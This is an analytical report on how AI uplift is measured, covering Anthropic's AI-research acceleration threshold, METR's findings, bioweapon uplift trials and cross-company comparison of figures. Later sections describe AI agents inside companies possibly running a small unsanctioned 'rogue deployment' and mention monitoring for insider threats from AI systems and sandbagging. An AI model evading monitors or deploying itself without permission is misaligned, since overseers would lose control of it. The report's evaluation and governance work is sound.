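Anthropic based its determination of 10 November on its expectations for future models and on how fast the company is progressing overall, not on observations of its current models. According to the system card published the day before, Mythos 5.2 doesn't meet the threshold. Zinner points out that both can be true, because the system card is about a single model and the determination is about where the company's research is heading.

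Allowing expectations to count makes sense for a threshold of this kind, because benchmark scores show an acceleration only after the research behind them is finished, and the safeguards are supposed to be ready before then. In October, Anthropic warned in its prospectus that it might not recognise a significant acceleration until afterwards, and on 2 November it added that this had already happened.

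However, nobody outside Anthropic can check what it expects. According to Zinner, the company doesn't specify which future models it has in mind, how much acceleration it expects or when. METR saw forecasts for a future model, but Anthropic redacted them from the public report. Anthropic says it is still assessing the underlying data and the implications of meeting the threshold.

Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish responded to METR's findings on 5 November, five days before the determination. In the statement ETV Bharat reproduces, he wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He promised a report within weeks that would also cover new steps on safety and security and where the company stood against its policy. Anthropic does not appear to have published that report by the end of November. The company disclosed the determination in a share filing, and Zinner found no separate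 announcement in its newsroom.

### What they disagree about

The factual disagreement is fairly small. Estimates of the recent acceleration cluster a little below 2, and Anthropic and METR explain it in similar ways. According to Rodriguez's summary in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, METR thinks hiring, new data or a research breakthrough may have started the speedup but can't explain why it has lasted. Anthropic's August report also credits AI with sustaining the faster trends. Neither organisation knows how much faster progress is than it would be without AI, and benchmark data can't show that directly.

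The wording of the threshold leaves more room for disagreement over whether AI has caused a speedup that hiring started and AI later kept going. AI would not be the cause if the question is what changed in 2025, but it might be if the question is what would happen if Anthropic switched its agents off tomorrow. The second question is closer to the purpose of the threshold, which is to detect when AI has begun to drive its own improvement.

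People also disagree about how sure a company should be before it says it has crossed a threshold. Treating METR's interval of 1.5 to 2.8 as a rough probability distribution around 1.9 gives about a 40% chance that the true acceleration is above 2, so "plausibly crossed" and "probably not crossed" would both describe the evidence. Anthropic was more cautious elsewhere in its August report. According to Webull, the company raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low" because of uncertainty, even though its existing arguments would probably still have supported the lower rating. It was also acting as though its models had crossed a threshold for biological and chemical weapons, but it didn't do the same for accelerated research until November.

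METR and Anthropic may be measuring different things. METR's judgement of a twofold acceleration applies to well-specified tasks, while Anthropic's threshold covers AI capabilities in aggregate, which may be improving more slowly. Anthropic could settle this part of the dispute by naming the index and the baseline years in its policy, but it would then be tied to an index that may soon stop measuring its best models well.

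### What happens after a crossing

Crossing a threshold has different consequences at each company. OpenAI requires safeguards before it deploys a model that reaches High. At Critical, it also requires them during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. Anthropic's policy calls for an "eyes on everything" state, in which the company records critical AI development activity and uses AI to look for threats from insiders, including its own AI systems. The company also plans security research and systematic checks on whether its models are aligned. Zinner notes that Anthropic separates these plans from more demanding recommendations for the whole industry, which it doesn't commit to following alone.

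Anthropic told investors in its 2 November prospectus that it didn't expect to be able to safely let Claude design future frontier models without substantial human oversight and understanding, according to the Romanian news article *Anthropic avertizează asupra riscului de a pierde controlul asupra inteligenței artificiale*. On 30 November, chief executive Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. After training a model that advances the frontier, the company would also wait 14 days before using it for research to make later models more capable.

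Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that outsiders can't verify the delay because they never saw the original date and won't see the new one. It also notes that Anthropic disclosed a delay of more than a month in its October prospectus, before it declared the threshold met. This makes it hard to attribute the delay to the threshold. A different weakness of the 14-day rule is that Anthropic itself decides which work counts as capabilities research and which as safety research.

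OpenAI has faced a similar complaint about who makes these decisions. *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, a forum post, notes that the system card for GPT-5.5 names outside evaluators for biology, cybersecurity and sandbagging (deliberate underperformance on tests) but none for self-improvement. It argues that independent bodies should decide whether a company has crossed a threshold, and that OpenAI should define in advance what a "superhuman" research scientist is and which safeguards are good enough for Critical. Defining these terms matters at least as much as independent review, because METR's staff could still disagree about a threshold after 11 weeks of unusual access to Anthropic when its baseline left so much undefined.

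## Help towards biological weapons: how study design sets the figure

The three companies' safety policies also have thresholds for biological weapons. Uplift is easier to test here than in AI research, because a company can give a model to half the volunteers in a study and compare the two halves' results, whereas it can't rerun its past year without AI. Researchers have run such tests with written plans and with harmless laboratory work that needs similar skills. Their results range from no detectable benefit to scores 2.5 times as high, but the studies differ so much in participants, baseline and outcome that the results can't be ranked.

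### Who gets the help, and compared with what

Developers disagree about whose progress towards a weapon should count as uplift.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 has two thresholds for biological and chemical weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain a known weapon and use it. It reaches CB-2 if it can replace the scarce expertise that novel weapons require, so that a well-resourced team would no longer need to recruit one of a few world-leading specialists.

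The second version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework also separates known threats from new ones. Its High level concerns help to "novices", defined as anyone with a basic relevant technical background. Google DeepMind's framework describes potential users by their resources instead of their training.

| Threshold | Who gets the help | What the help achieves | Baseline in the definition |
|---|---|---|---|
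| Anthropic, CB-1 | People with a basic technical background | Making or obtaining a known weapon and using it | None |
| Anthropic, CB-2 | A well-resourced team | Novel weapons without a world-leading specialist | The same team, which would have to recruit one |
| OpenAI, High | Novices with a basic technical background | Creating a known threat | Tools available in 2021 |
| OpenAI, Critical (first sign) | An expert | Developing a highly dangerous new threat | None |
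| Google DeepMind, uplift level 1 | Actors with low to medium resources | Additional expected harm on a severe scale | None |

Suppose a new model helps science graduates a great deal, but no more than a free model that anyone can already download. It could reach OpenAI's High level, because nobody had such a tool in 2021. Whether it reaches CB-1 depends on whether "significantly help" means compared with the internet or with the free model. It might not reach Google DeepMind's level, because people could do the same harm with the free model.

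Anthropic changed the wording of its CB-2 threshold in 2026, and its August risk report lists this among the changes to its policy. In *Claude Opus 4.8*, thezvi objects that the old wording covered any significant help to people developing novel weapons, while the new wording counts only the replacement of top specialists. That makes the threshold strictly harder to reach, although the system card called the change a clarification. The objection is sound, since a model could save a capable team a year of ordinary work without replacing any specialist. But the new wording gives evaluators something definite to compare a model with, which the word "significantly" in the old wording did not.

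Neither of Anthropic's thresholds specifies a number, so the company has to judge when a model crosses one. The summary of the Mythos 5.1 card says the model has CB-1 capabilities, but a later section says that it is hard to be fully confident about this and that Anthropic treats the model as having them to be safe.

### The developers' own trials

In January 2024, OpenAI published an early trial with 50 biologists who had doctorates and laboratory experience and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. Half of each group, chosen at random, could use GPT-4 and the internet, while the other half could use only the internet. Experts graded their written answers to questions about creating a biological threat. On a 10-point scale for accuracy, average scores were higher with GPT-4 by 0.88 points for the biologists and 0.25 for the students, but neither difference was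 statistically significant. The trial is now mainly of historical interest because GPT-4 is far weaker than current models.

Anthropic ran a similar trial for Claude Opus 4 in 2025. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, describes the design in *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), part of its comparison of AI companies. Groups of 8 to 10 contractors had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had only basic internet resources, while another group also had Claude without its safeguards. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans with a detailed rubric.

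The control group scored 25% on average and the group with Opus 4 scored 63%, which is 2.5 times as high. Because scores cannot exceed 100%, no model could have produced a ratio above 4 against that control group. The ratio is also sensitive to individual scores. If one control participant had scored 40 points higher, the control average would have been 29% or 30%, and the ratio about 2.1 or 2.2. Anthropic's *System card* (2025) considered the trial alongside other tests and did not treat it as decisive by itself. The company could not rule out that the model needed stronger protection, and released Opus 4 with the stricter safeguards.

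The Future of Life Institute listed no human trial for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, DeepSeek or Zhipu AI as of July 2025. OpenAI's early study was 18 months old by then, so the list presumably covers only newer models. It may also have missed trials that companies kept private. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, interviewed 16 researchers about 16 human uplift studies. Because of security or commercial concerns, the researchers didn't expect to publish three of the studies.

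Anthropic has continued to run exercises with human participants for its 2026 models, but has changed what they measure. The February card for Claude Opus 4.6 includes a trial of creative biology. For Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic counted critical failures in the virology protocols that participants wrote, none of which was complete. *Section 2*, an online summary of the system card, reports an average of 4.3 failures with Mythos Preview, 6.6 with Opus 4.6 and 5.6 with Opus 4.5.

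The September exercises for Mythos 5.1 had no group working without AI. Experts developed scenarios with the model and then rated its uplift from 0 to 4. A score of 0 meant nothing useful beyond textbooks and a simple web search, and 4 meant insights comparable to those of a world-leading expert. The biology experts' median score was 2, which meant that the model gave specific information that saves an expert meaningful time, not that it doubled their performance. Of three chemistry experts, two thought the model comparable to a knowledgeable specialist and the third gave it 0, which suggests that the rating depends heavily on who uses the model and for what.

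In another September exercise, five biologists with doctorates each worked with a specialist in language models on a defensive problem, protecting a crop from a hypothetical engineered disease. Two of the five teams included specialists in plant disease. Those teams scored slightly higher, but the graders could not reliably tell their work from the generalists'. The firm that ran the exercise concluded that generalists with AI largely overcome the gap in expertise, and Anthropic agreed. The comparison doesn't quite match CB-2, however, because the specialists had AI too. A closer test would compare generalists who have AI with specialists who don't.

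For Mythos 5.2, released in November, graders estimated that reproducing the teams' submissions without the model would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for Opus 5.5, according to system card extracts quoted in thezvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. If 16 hours of work make two working days, 15 days would be a speedup of 7.5 times. In METR's terms this is uplift on new tasks, so it can rise just because a model writes longer reports. No report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

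An outside assessment, MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, encourages Anthropic to scale up its human exercises, develop new tests for CB-2 with third parties and commission independent risk assessments. Larger exercises would help with the problem of small samples, but they would not settle which comparison to make.

### How a new baseline shrinks the ratio

In an invented series of trials, people with only the internet score 20 out of 100 on a planning task. A company then tests four models in turn:

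| Model | Score | Ratio to internet only | Ratio to the previous model |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 40 | 2.0 | |
| Second | 48 | 2.4 | 1.2 |
| Third | 58 | 2.9 | 1.2 |
| Fourth | 69 | 3.5 | 1.2 |

If the company switches its baseline from the internet to last year's model when it tests the fourth model, its published uplift falls from 2.9 to 1.2, even though the new model is the most capable so far. If it had compared each model with the previous one, every report would have shown the same small gain while total uplift over the internet grew to 3.5.

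One researcher whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed calls this the "boiling frog" problem. Anthropic's reports show how it could arise. Mythos 5.1 made modest gains over Mythos 5 and Opus 5, according to its card. Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1, according to its *System Card* (Anthropic, 2026), and thezvi calls the biology results for Mythos 5.2 a modest improvement. Each description may be accurate, but a reader who sees one report at a time could easily miss the total change. Anthropic does not rely only on these comparisons, because the thresholds are fixed.

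Comparing a model with an earlier one can also exaggerate a gain. Participants made 35% fewer critical failures with Mythos Preview than with Opus 4.6, but 23% fewer than with the older Opus 4.5. Either Opus 4.6 was less helpful than Opus 4.5 for this task, or chance differences between the groups were large enough to reverse their order.

The right baseline depends on the decision. A company should compare the model with what people can already get if it wants to judge how much risk a release adds, and with the internet if it wants to judge whether models of this kind need safeguards at all. An earlier model without safeguards suits neither purpose if the public could never use it in that form, because a dangerous user would have to turn to the internet, use a weaker public model or try to get around the safeguards.

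"Internet only" is also becoming a less definite baseline, since search engines now answer many queries with AI. Paskov and colleagues distinguish the control, the comparison group inside one study, from the baseline, a reference point for comparing results across studies and years. They report that researchers want conventions for both. OpenAI's fixed year is a stable baseline, but building a control group that matches it gets harder each year.

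### 153 novices in a laboratory

In the largest public trial of hands-on work, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tried to create such a control group by blocking AI tools, including the AI summaries in search results. They recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, with no more than two weeks of experience in the relevant techniques. Participants attended up to 39 four-hour laboratory sessions over eight weeks in summer 2025. The tasks used harmless materials to represent the skills needed to produce a virus from a known genetic sequence.

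Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without safety filters, and 76 to use only the internet. Nobody taught either group the laboratory work, and the staff who assessed the results did not know which group a sample came from. One of the funders was the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose founders include all three developers. The funders advised on the design but had no authority over it.

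The main outcome, fixed in advance, was completing all three core tasks. Four people with AI did this (5.2%), compared with five without it (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. There were so few successes that two more in the AI group would have put it ahead.

Hong and colleagues had planned for 18.8% of the control group and 40.4% of the AI group to succeed. Subject experts and skilled forecasters had predicted 12% and 27%. The work proved much harder than any of them expected, so the trial was too small. If AI had doubled the odds of success, raising the rate from 6.6% to about 12%, the trial would have had a 36% chance of detecting it. By a standard approximation, the trial would have needed about 250 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2%.

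The data are compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters and with AI multiplying it by 2.6, so it is correct to summarise the main result as "no effect found" but not as "AI has no effect".

The case for some uplift comes from a later analysis that combines all five tasks and accounts for differences in task difficulty and participants' skill. It estimates that AI multiplies the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. It puts the probability that the true ratio is above 1 at 85.5%, so some uplift is likely but not established. The interval for the main outcome has the same upper limit by coincidence.

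This analysis uses more of the data, since someone who completed two of the three tasks counts as a failure on the main outcome. It is weaker evidence in one respect, because Hong and colleagues chose it after the low success rates had become clear. They compared several statistical models and obtained similar pooled estimates, so the result doesn't depend on one particular model.

Other results mostly point the same way. A larger share of the people with AI succeeded at growing cells (68.8% compared with 55.3%), and they succeeded about six days earlier. Hong and colleagues divided the tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group was ahead at 21 of them. Those 21 results aren't independent, because someone who reaches a late step has passed the earlier ones. A few capable people in one group can therefore raise its figures at every step.

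The two headline results also measure different things. If AI multiplied success by 1.4 on each of three independent tasks, it would multiply the chance of completing all three by 1.4³ ≈ 2.7. For the core sequence, Hong and colleagues' model gives only 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. Success on one task isn't independent of success on another, and AI may help with one task and not the next, so it isn't valid to multiply the typical-task figure across the stages of a longer project.

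The trial left out obtaining materials, setting up a laboratory and joining the tasks into one project. The models it used are now more than a year old, and participants had four hours of training in how to use them. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as a worst case. No trial appears to have tested novices using a 2026 model in a laboratory.

### Ten people at Los Alamos

A smaller laboratory study shows how much an uplift figure can change when only the definition of success changes. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) reports on ten Los Alamos National Laboratory employees with no laboratory experience who tried a common three-day procedure that makes bacteria produce a harmless protein. Five had the internet and OpenAI's model o1, and five had only the internet. Each participant could try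 twice.

| Definition of success | With AI | Internet only | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished on the first attempt | 3 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 3.0 |
| Finished within two attempts | 4 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 1.3 |
| Finished, and a test found the protein | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 1.5 |

All three ratios come from the same ten people. Even the largest is weak evidence of uplift, because if AI made no difference, chance would give the AI group a lead at least this big about a quarter of the time. Romero-Severson and colleagues say only that the results are consistent with uplift. An expert also helped participants who got stuck, so both groups' success rates are higher than they would have been without that help.

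The fall from 3.0 to 1.3 illustrates a general effect, which is that people without AI have time to catch up when they can keep trying. Suppose AI doubles the chance of success per attempt from 0.5% to 1%, and people have a 1% chance of giving up after each failure. The chance of eventually succeeding is then about 33% without AI and 50% with it. The ratio falls from 2 per attempt to 1.5 overall, while the gap grows from 0.5 to about 17 percentage points. A study of single attempts would therefore overstate the ratio for a persistent person and greatly understate the difference in percentage points.

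The main studies with human participants compare as follows:

| Study | Participants | Baseline | Outcome | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | 50 biologists and 50 students | Internet only | Accuracy of written answers, out of 10 | 0.88 and 0.25 points higher with GPT-4 |
| Anthropic, 2025 | Groups of 8 to 10 contractors | Internet only | Score for a written plan | 63% with Opus 4, 25% without |
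| Anthropic, Mythos Preview | People using one of three Claude models | Earlier Claude models | Critical failures in a written protocol | 4.3, compared with 5.6 and 6.6 |
| Anthropic, Mythos 5.1 | Biology experts | Textbooks and web search, as part of the rating scale | Experts' own rating, 0 to 4 | Median 2 |
| Romero-Severson and colleagues | 10 people without laboratory experience | Internet only | Finishing a procedure within two attempts | 4 of 5 with AI, 3 of 5 without |
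| Hong and colleagues | 153 novices | Internet with AI blocked | Finishing three laboratory tasks | 5.2% with AI, 6.6% without |

### Why a plan and a laboratory can give different answers

Anthropic's ratio of 2.5 for written plans and Hong and colleagues' 1.4 for laboratory tasks could both reflect the same underlying help from AI. One reason is that a rubric usually gives partial credit, while a single mistake can make laboratory work fail.

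Suppose a plan has five critical steps, and a single wrong step stops the work. People with only the internet get two steps right, and people with AI get four. Their rubric scores are 40% and 80%, a ratio of 2, but nobody in either group could succeed. If a later model helps people get the fifth step right too, their score rises by a factor of only 1.25, but the work becomes possible. Written scores can therefore overstate progress for years and then understate the improvement that makes the work possible. The Mythos Preview trial seems to fit the first part of this pattern, with a third fewer critical failures than with Opus 4.6 but still no complete protocol.

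Another reason is that a model can write most of a plan itself, while a laboratory result also requires a person to understand the advice and carry it out. Mythos 5.1 scores 0.58 on a test of practical virology questions, and experts average 0.22. Hong and colleagues chose their models partly for good results on the same test, yet participants with AI did not clearly outperform those without it. The AI group asked for materials sooner but was no more likely to ask for the right ones. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, and people who used AI more did no better at growing cells than those who used it less.

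Novices may also be unable to tell good advice from bad. In an early version of the Los Alamos study, volunteers repeatedly got instructions from a model to press a red button on equipment that had none. Anthropic's testers found that Mythos 5.1 gave overoptimistic plans and corrected them when challenged, so people who knew what to challenge caught errors that others left in their plans. If novices miss such errors, AI could help experts more than novices even when both receive the same answers, and we could learn little about one group from a trial with the other.

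The gap could narrow without any improvement in models' knowledge. One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees expects little uplift for a complete novice who has never used AI, but perhaps a great deal for the same person after six months of practice. A mistake can also matter less in a laboratory than in a graded written plan, because a failed experiment shows that something is wrong. More than half of Hong and colleagues' control group learned to grow cells without AI, though experts had thought this would be hard to learn without a teacher.

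### Describing what happens, or testing for an effect

Romero-Severson and colleagues conclude from their pilot that formal hypothesis tests don't make sense for uplift studies. People differ too much in aptitude and motivation, affordable studies are too small, and a model may be obsolete before the results are ready. They would rather record in detail how people use the AI, where they make mistakes and how they recover. Such observations can suggest remedies. For example, after seeing how much trouble the invented red button caused, they propose that models could refuse to give specific operating instructions for common laboratory equipment.

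The strongest argument for this view is that reporting only "not significant" from a small study is close to useless, and dangerous if a company takes it as reassurance. Hong and colleagues' step-by-step records also explain more than their main result does. But describing how people worked can't replace comparing those who had AI with those who didn't. The Los Alamos volunteers with AI ran into confusing advice and still finished more often than the others, so someone who had only watched them struggle might have concluded that AI was holding them back. Variation between people also makes impressions from a handful of them less reliable, which is a reason to randomise more people.

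Romero-Severson and colleagues also argue that nobody currently needs a single go/no-go answer from these studies. That was already doubtful when they wrote it, because seven months earlier Anthropic had to decide whether Claude Opus 4 needed stricter safeguards and used an uplift trial as part of the evidence.

Paskov and colleagues offer a more moderate alternative. One of their interviewees recommends estimating the size of an effect instead of relying only on a test of its direction. They want policy decisions to draw on several studies with different designs, and propose shared tasks and access to fixed versions of models. The last of these would have helped Hong and colleagues, whose participants gained access to GPT-5 partway through the trial. (Hong is also one of the authors of Paskov's paper, so the two aren't fully independent.)

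The paper doesn't test these proposals, which rest on the opinions of 16 people, only one of whom worked at an AI company. Waiting for several studies is also slow compared with the pace of model releases. Hong and colleagues published their results six months after the last laboratory session, while Anthropic released Mythos 5.1, Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2 within ten weeks. Shared tasks would make studies easier to compare, but developers could also train their models on them. Better reporting would be easier. Another interviewee complains that company documents often leave out whether participants had a day or a week. The STREAM reporting standard is meant to close this gap.

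A standard test starts from the assumption that AI makes no difference, so the smaller the trial, the more likely the model is to pass. For safety decisions, it would help most if a company instead named the largest uplift it would tolerate and required a trial to rule out anything bigger. A small trial with a wide interval would then count against releasing the model without safeguards. By this standard, Hong and colleagues' estimate for a typical task would pass if the limit were a factor of 3 and fail if it were 2, because the upper end of its interval is 2.62. None of the three companies' thresholds for biological weapons contains such a limit.

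## When figures from different developers can be combined

Most uplift figures change a lot when one of the six choices behind them changes. For each case so far, the table gives the choice with the largest calculated effect.

| Case | Choice that moved the figure most | Results | Larger result divided by smaller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timed coding trial, late 2025 | Population: new or returning developers | 1.04 or 1.22 times as fast | 1.2 |
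| Anthropic's staff polls, 2026 | System: Mythos 5 or the most capable internal model | About 6 or 12 times | 2 |
| Growth of OpenAI's index | Baseline: the industry since September 2024, or before that year's change | 1.17 or about 2.3 times | 2 |
| Claude's effect on US productivity growth | Task basket: common tasks only, or rare ones too | 1.8 or about 5 points a year | 2.8 |
| Invented log of the cautious laboratory | Task basket: all tasks, or only those given to agents | 24% or 67% | 2.8 |
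| Survey of 349 technical workers | Outcome: value or speed | 1.4–2 or 3 times | 1.5 to 2.1 |
| Merged code at Anthropic | Outcome: research output or lines of code | 2.8 or 8 times | 2.8 |
| Laboratory trial with 153 novices | Outcome: all three core tasks, or a typical task | 0.79 or 1.4 times | 1.8 |
| Laboratory study with ten people | Outcome: finishing within two attempts, or on the first | 1.3 or 3 times | 2.3 |
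| Growth of Anthropic's index | Statistic: assumed spread of task difficulty | 1.1 or 2.9 times | 2.6 |

In nine of the ten cases, a single choice changed the figure by a factor of roughly 1.5 to 3. If one developer reports twice as much uplift as another, different definitions alone could explain the gap. The coding trial looks more stable partly because nobody could measure the effect of the tasks that developers withheld.

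Outcome comes up most often, but that may be because its effect is the easiest to see. Researchers can calculate several outcomes from the same data, while a different population or baseline usually requires a new study.

Readers can't discount every figure by the same amount either, because in the table Anthropic's headline figure was the higher of the two results for merged code but the lower of the two for the US economy.

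### What pooling requires

Averaging two developers' figures makes sense if both estimate the same quantity, or if there is a known way to convert one into the other. An industry total also requires weights.

Suppose developer A reports a researcher uplift of 2, and developer B reports that its researchers write 5 times as much code. The simplest of Kwa's models converts B's figure to researcher uplift by raising it to the power of β, the share of time that researchers spent coding before AI. B's uplift is about 1.7 if β is one third, which is lower than A's, and about 2.2 if β is one half, which is higher. The conversion is therefore usable only if B has measured β.

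The right weights depend on which total the combined figure is meant to describe. Suppose developer A has 1,000 researchers with an uplift of 3, developer B has 3,000 with an uplift of 1.5, and each researcher would produce one unit of work without AI. With AI, their combined output rises from 4,000 units to 3,000 + 4,500 = 7,500, a factor of about 1.9. The simple average of 3 and 1.5 is 2.25, which is too high because it ignores B's larger staff. Giving more weight to more precise results, as statisticians often do when pooling medical trials, could make a careful survey at a tiny company count for more than a rough one at a very large company.

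Some questions about the industry depend on one developer's figure rather than an average. How fast the best available models improve depends on whichever developer is ahead, so a second-place developer that doubles its pace but stays behind doesn't speed up that improvement. An average is even less useful for assessing misuse, because a dangerous user would look for the most helpful model. If three public models add 0, 2 and 20 percentage points to a novice's chance of success, the average is about 7 points, but the added risk is much closer to 20.

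### Two developers that swap places

Even when two developers use the same outcome, baseline and statistic, which one has the higher uplift can depend on the task basket. Suppose AI makes coding 8 times as fast at developer A but doesn't speed up its analysis of experiments. At developer B, AI makes coding twice as fast and analysis 4 times as fast. The table gives each developer's speed uplift on two baskets of work that would each take 100 hours without AI.

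| Task basket | Developer A | Developer B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 hours of coding, 20 of analysis | 100/30 ≈ 3.3 | 100/45 ≈ 2.2 | 2.8 |
| 20 hours of coding, 80 of analysis | 100/82.5 ≈ 1.2 | 100/30 ≈ 3.3 | 2.3 |

A is ahead on the first basket and B on the second. If A mostly writes code and B mostly analyses experiments, and each calculates its figure from its own mix of work, both will report 3.3. A journalist might write that AI makes research 3.3 times as fast across the industry. That figure is higher than the correct average for either basket, and it hides that the two companies benefit from AI in almost opposite ways.

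Neither basket is wrong, so more careful measurement won't settle which developer is ahead. The developers could avoid the problem by publishing the speedup for each kind of task (8 and 1 for A, 2 and 4 for B), so readers could choose their own basket. If one developer had the larger speedup on every kind of task, it would be ahead on any shared basket, and the choice of basket would affect only the size of its lead.

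### What survives without common definitions

Combining figures to show only the direction of change requires the least agreement between developers' definitions. If one company's code count and another's staff survey both rise, and neither company has changed its method, their different definitions can't explain the rise.

But different measures don't always agree even on direction. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* tested whether progress had sped up on four measures of AI capability. It found no acceleration on one of them, an index built from the benchmark WeirdML V2, where a single straight line fitted best. In this benchmark, models get only five attempts to submit working code and can't use external tools. Epoch AI suggests developers have not focused their recent training on such conditions. A company that worked mostly under those conditions might have seen no acceleration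 while its competitors did.

A trend in one company's figures is also informative if the company keeps measuring them the same way. Trends at different companies have no common scale, so averaging their slopes would be a mistake, but readers can compare their timing. If four companies' figures all began rising faster in the same quarter, the cause would probably be industry-wide. It could be a new research method or more computing power, so the timing alone would not show that AI was responsible.

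Upper and lower bounds are the most useful of these, because readers can combine them even when companies used different methods to find them. Suppose A and B would produce the same amount without AI, and they can show that their value uplifts are between 1.3 and 1.8 for A and between 1.5 and 2.6 for B. Their combined uplift is then between 1.4 and 2.2. Because the ranges overlap, they don't establish which company gained more. If B could show a lower bound of 1.9, it would be clear that B did. Under METR's assumptions about how people choose their tasks, uplift on old tasks and uplift on new tasks could serve as the two bounds.

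### One instrument for every company

The most direct way to get comparable figures is to ask staff at every company the same questions. METR's survey could be a starting point, because people at many employers have already answered it. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), suggests that AI companies could hire outside organisations to survey their researchers using a standard protocol.

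The questions would need careful wording. One of the paper's sample questions asks what percentage speed-up people experience on a task. Someone whose two-hour task now takes one hour could reasonably answer 50%, for the time saved, or 100%, for the increase in speed.

A shared questionnaire would not remove differences between the people answering it. METR's own staff may have given low estimates out of caution, while a company whose staff are unusually enthusiastic about AI would get high ones.

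Chan and colleagues rate staff surveys as low in sensitivity because subjective answers are of little use to competitors, which weakens any company's objection that the answers are trade secrets. They rate the distribution of computing power and the role of AI in major decisions as high in sensitivity.

A more serious objection is that a common measure can make a poor definition hard to replace. If every company had agreed in 2024 to report lines of code per engineer, they would now have more than two years of comparable data on something only loosely related to research progress, and they would be more reluctant to drop the measure as the series grew.

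### Reporting under two methods

Companies can change a definition without losing the old series if they report under both methods for a while. Suppose a company's automation share is 30% by its old method and 15% by its new one. The next quarter it publishes only the new figure, 25%. A reader who assumes the old method always gives double the new figure would put the old figure at 50%. If the company had run the old method again, it might have found 40%. Readers can work out a conversion from one quarter of overlap, but they need several quarters to see whether it is stable.

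OpenAI already has the data to publish its agents' success rates both with human help allowed and with it excluded for each month from March to July 2026. Its September measure allowed help and covered January to July, while its November measure excluded help and began in March.

Double reporting could also work between companies. Anthropic could use its own work records to calculate the same success rate that OpenAI reports, and OpenAI could rate its research on the scale that Anthropic used. Neither would have to show its records to the other, and both already use AI models to classify work. The two AI raters might apply the same rules differently, so both should also rate one shared set of sample records. Double reporting would probably be the easiest way to find out how much AI uplift differs between the two companies.

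### One evaluator with access everywhere

An outside evaluator could apply one method at every company. The closest precedent is METR's Frontier Risk Report of 19 May 2026, which assesses the risk of losing control of AI systems. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) explains that METR had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and to non-public information about how the companies used them. METR judged what the models could do from evidence that included six benchmarks, eight open-ended challenges and the companies' own accounts.

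METR concluded that AI agents inside these companies could plausibly have started a small "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but that they could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation. These conclusions set a lower and an upper limit on what agents could do, so METR could apply them to four companies without first putting the companies on a common scale.

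METR also wrote a private report on each company, according to Neal & Leroy (2026), the law firm that advised it on the agreements. Private reports partly address the objection about trade secrets, because an evaluator can use confidential evidence and publish only its conclusions. METR wants to repeat these company-wide assessments at intervals instead of examining each model at its release. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) had already set the goal of assessing risk across the whole industry.

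The Frontier Risk Report is a better precedent for access than for measuring uplift. Judging by METR's summary, it contains no common uplift figure, and METR's later study of acceleration covered only Anthropic. METR tests public models the same way for every developer, most recently in work by Kinniment and colleagues, but these tests measure what models can do, not how much they speed up a company's research.

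Access in the Frontier Risk project was also unequal. A METR researcher spent several weeks inside Anthropic testing its systems for monitoring AI agents, which METR describes as the most unusual part of its evidence on safeguards. Unequal access could distort a comparison of uplift. Infobae reports that METR arrived at an acceleration of 1.9 for Anthropic, instead of the company's own 1.7, by including newer unreleased models. If METR could see such models at one company but not at another, the first might appear to be accelerating more for that reason alone.

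Companies' right to redact evidence causes a similar problem, as it did in METR's acceleration study. The companies could agree in advance on a few results that none of them could redact, such as each company's acceleration rounded to the nearest half. Rounded totals would reveal little to competitors.

Publishing only an industry average would not always keep each company's figure private. If two companies contribute and the average is 2, the one with a figure of 1.6 can work out that the other's is 2.4. With four companies, each can calculate only the average of the other three.

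METR's *Featured Research*, an index of its work, says that METR takes no payment for its risk assessments. METR still depends on the companies' cooperation, though. A company that expects to compare badly can decline to take part, and the remaining companies' average would then look better than the industry's.

### Reporting standards

Reporting standards are less demanding, because each company keeps its own test and describes it well enough for readers to see how it differs from others. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) set out such a standard for benchmarks of chemical and biological capabilities, after consulting 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies.

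Under STREAM, a company would explain which threat a test relates to and which results would rule a dangerous capability in or out. It would describe the questions and the grading, the exact version of the model, any active safeguards, and the uncertainty in the results. If it compared the model with people, it would say who they were and how their test differed from the model's. It would state what evidence would overturn its conclusions and report any notable disagreement about them. If a detail could help an attacker, the company would give it to an independent body and include a statement from that body in the published report.

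McCaslin and colleagues give an example of why such details matter. In its report on the model o3, OpenAI used the published benchmark ProtocolQA but changed the questions from multiple-choice to open-ended. Guessing earns points in the first format but almost none in the second, so another company's score on the original version would not be comparable to OpenAI's, even though both tests have the same name.

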